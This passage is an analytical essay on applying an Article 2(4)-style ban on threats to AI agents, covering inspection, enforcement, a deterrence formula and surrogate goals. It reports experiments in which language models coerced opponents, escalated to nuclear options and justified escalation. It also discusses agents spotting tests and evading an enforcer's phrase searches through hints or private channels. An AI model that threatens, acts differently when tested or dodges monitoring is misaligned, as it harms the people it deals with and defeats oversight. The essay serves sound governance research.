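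Nuclear doctrines partly fall outside Article 2(4) because many lawyers think a threat needs a specific target. AI agents could exploit the same gap. A trading agent might announce, without naming a competitor, that it will wreck the systems of anyone who undercuts its prices. Every competitor would understand that the threat applied to it, just as the Soviet Union almost certainly understood that Sweden's rule on submerged submarines applied to it. A ban for agents should therefore cover conditional policies as well as individual messages.

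A ban on threats would be easier to apply to AI agents than to states. Nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis to find out what each side would have done, but inspectors could read an agent's instructions or run copies of it through thousands of test situations to see which events led it to retaliate and how severely.

Inspection would also let agents threaten without sending a message. If Bob's agent can read the instructions of Alice's agent and finds a line that orders retaliation, it has received the threat. This resembles Nauru's argument to the ICJ that a nuclear arsenal is a threat by its very existence. But unlike a missile, a written instruction to retaliate shows when it would be carried out, so the enforcer could judge the instruction itself without having to treat every dangerous capability as a threat.

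Reading an agent's instructions is not enough if it runs on a language model, because much of its behaviour comes from training and is not written down in readable form. Testing has limits too. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

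Even the language of the prompt can matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) suggests asking in Japanese, and Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, and Smith and colleagues did not actively control for this. An inspector would need many runs under varied conditions to estimate how often an agent makes threats, and even then could not certify that it never would.

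### Who would enforce the ban?

The Security Council has apparently never imposed sanctions for a threat alone, and the veto is one reason. An enforcer without a veto would remove that reason. But the Council also did little about threats between small states, and targets that gave in had reason to keep quiet.

AI agents could leave better evidence of threats than governments do. If agents had to keep records of their messages, an enforcer could search them for threats without waiting for a complaint. But agents could respond by using private channels or hinting. Governments already call their threats "warnings", and an agent that knew which phrases an enforcer searched for could avoid them.

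Persuading the strongest parties to join a ban would also be hard. The great powers kept a veto over enforcement when they agreed to the Charter, and companies and governments with the most capable agents might demand similar protection. Parties might be more willing to forgo that protection before they know whose agents will be strongest, since any of them could still end up as a target of threats.

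The enforcer would rely on threats too, because a penalty deters only if agents expect it. The Charter likewise allows the Council to threaten force. A ban for AI agents would need a similar exception for the enforcer, and removing the veto would remove one way to stop the enforcer from abusing it. An artificial enforcer might at least let everyone inspect its rules, whereas governments cannot inspect the private calculations of Council members. But its mandate would stay narrow only as long as nobody could rewrite it.

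AI agents could also act much faster than states. The Council took nine days to answer Kuwait's complaint about Iraq in 1994, whereas two AI agents could make a threat and agree to a concession within seconds. Human judges could not intervene in time, so the enforcer would have to act automatically or undo the result afterwards. There is a precedent for undoing the result in the law of treaties, under which a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat is void. An enforcer could similarly return money, but it could not reverse the disclosure of a secret.

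### When would a ban deter?

A simple calculation shows how much enforcement a ban might need. A threat pays on average if:

qG − (1 − q)C − pF > 0

Here q is the chance that the target gives in, and G is what the threatener then gains. C is the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat if the target refuses. The enforcer imposes a penalty with probability p, and F is the threatener's loss from that penalty. The formula assumes that the threatener always carries out a threat that fails, and that the risk of a penalty is the same whether or not the target gives in.

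Suppose that q = 0.5, G = 10, C = 4 and F = 20. The threatener expects to gain 0.5 × 10 = 5 from targets that give in and lose 0.5 × 4 = 2 on those that refuse, for a net gain of 3. The expected penalty is 20p, so the ban deters only if p is greater than 3/20, meaning that the enforcer punishes more than 15% of threats. If p is close to zero, as it has been for Council sanctions, the threatener still expects to gain nearly 3.

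| Situation | Expected gain before penalties | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3 | Above 15 per cent |
| A binding commitment raises q to 0.9 | 8.6 | Above 43 per cent |
| The enforcer undoes half of all concessions | 0.5 | Above 2.5 per cent |
| Copies make ten threats but face only one penalty between them | 30 | Even a certain penalty is too small |

Binding commitments are the main reason for wanting a ban, but they would also make it harder to enforce. If targets believe that an agent cannot back down, more of them give in, so each threat is worth more. Undoing concessions makes the ban easier to enforce because it directly reduces what an agent gains from a threat.

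Unlike states, AI agents can be copied, which makes a ban on threats harder to enforce. If the enforcer shuts down one copy, the owner can start another. When one copy carries out a threat, it can also make the other copies' threats more credible, so the loss from carrying it out is spread over many negotiations. The penalty would therefore have to grow with the number of threats, or fall on the owner.

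The scheduling experiment gives a rough idea of how small a penalty might deter coercion. Smith and colleagues scored the attacker's preferred time as 1, an acceptable time as 0.5 and no meeting as 0. If the attacker could get an acceptable time without coercion, it gains 0.5 when coercion succeeds and loses 0.5 when it fails. The success rate was 53.5 per cent, so the attacker gains about 0.035 on average if every other run counts as a failure. A penalty of 0.5 would outweigh that gain if the enforcer imposed it more than 7 per cent of the time. The figure for threats could be quite different, because the success rate includes runs in which the attacker made none.

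A ban may be unnecessary if enough targets refuse. With G = 10 and C = 4, a threat has a negative expected payoff, even without a penalty, once fewer than about 29 per cent of targets give in. Opponents in Payne's games de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, yet the models kept taking such actions. The payoffs in those games were different, so this does not prove that the models miscalculated. But a penalty deters only an agent that takes it into account, and the models' persistence is a reason to test whether agents do so before relying on penalties.

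### Making threats harmless

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a way to reduce the damage from threats without banning them. In their example, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could have given his agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim that draws threats away from what he values. The agent might, for instance, try as hard to prevent Alice from burning $100 of her own money as to prevent the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead and have the same chance of getting her way, but if the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

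Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. The model was supposed to respond to both in the same way. Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked much less well than further training or a three-step procedure. The procedure uses one prompt to check whether a message contains a threat to burn money, a second to rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and a third to respond to the rewritten version. It also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

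This approach needs no enforcer and no agreed list of forbidden acts. But Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, or she will go back to threatening the advertisements. Bob is also no safer from extortion, because his agent gives in as often as before. Surrogate goals could still be useful alongside a ban by limiting the harm from threats that the enforcer failed to prevent.

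### Defensive threats

Most lawyers read the Charter as allowing a state to threaten defensive force, and nuclear-armed states describe their weapons as defensive. If a ban for AI agents had a similar exception, almost any agent could claim it. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 justified escalation by arguing that a declining power could not risk looking weak, and agents could use the same argument to call nearly any threat self-defence.

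States need the exception because the Council may not come to their aid. An agent with a reliable enforcer would need it less, and might only have to warn an attacker that it would report the attack. But if the enforcer were slow or weak, a total ban would expose the agents that obeyed it to those that did not. The ban itself would then raise Forethought's worry that people with good values would lose their resources to extortion. The exception should therefore be narrower when the enforcer is more reliable.

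A rule for AI agents could also be more precise than Article 51. It might allow an agent to threaten only what would stop an attack, such as blocking the attacker's access, and forbid threats of punishment. Inspectors could check that only a listed attack would trigger the response and that the response had a limit. India's promise of "unacceptable damage" has no such limit.

Even precise defensive rules could cause a conflict if two agents misread each other. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent that this was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Two agents that retaliated automatically could escalate several times before a person noticed the original mistake. A required pause before retaliation would reduce that danger but would also give a real attacker more time.

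### Would an unenforced ban survive?

Article 2(4) has remained law through decades of unpunished threats, largely because governments still invoke it and none has claimed that it has lapsed. A law barring companies and governments from letting their AI agents make threats could survive in the same way, but its survival would not show that the agents obeyed it.

Training could make agents follow a rule that nobody enforces. In the scheduling experiment, the Claude models almost never made threats, even when they were instructed to coerce and no enforcer was watching. Rules that governments announce can also influence what models recommend. In a small follow-up by Jensen and colleagues, models cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first in a quarter of the answers they gave on its behalf.

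But training can also remove such restraint. A developer might drop it because customers wanted tougher negotiators, or an agent might learn from its results that threats worked and went unpunished. Neither change would require anyone to repeal the ban or argue against it. Lawyers can tell from what governments say that the Charter's ban is still law. An agent owner's statements would be much weaker evidence, because the owner could sincerely support a ban that the agent had learned to ignore.
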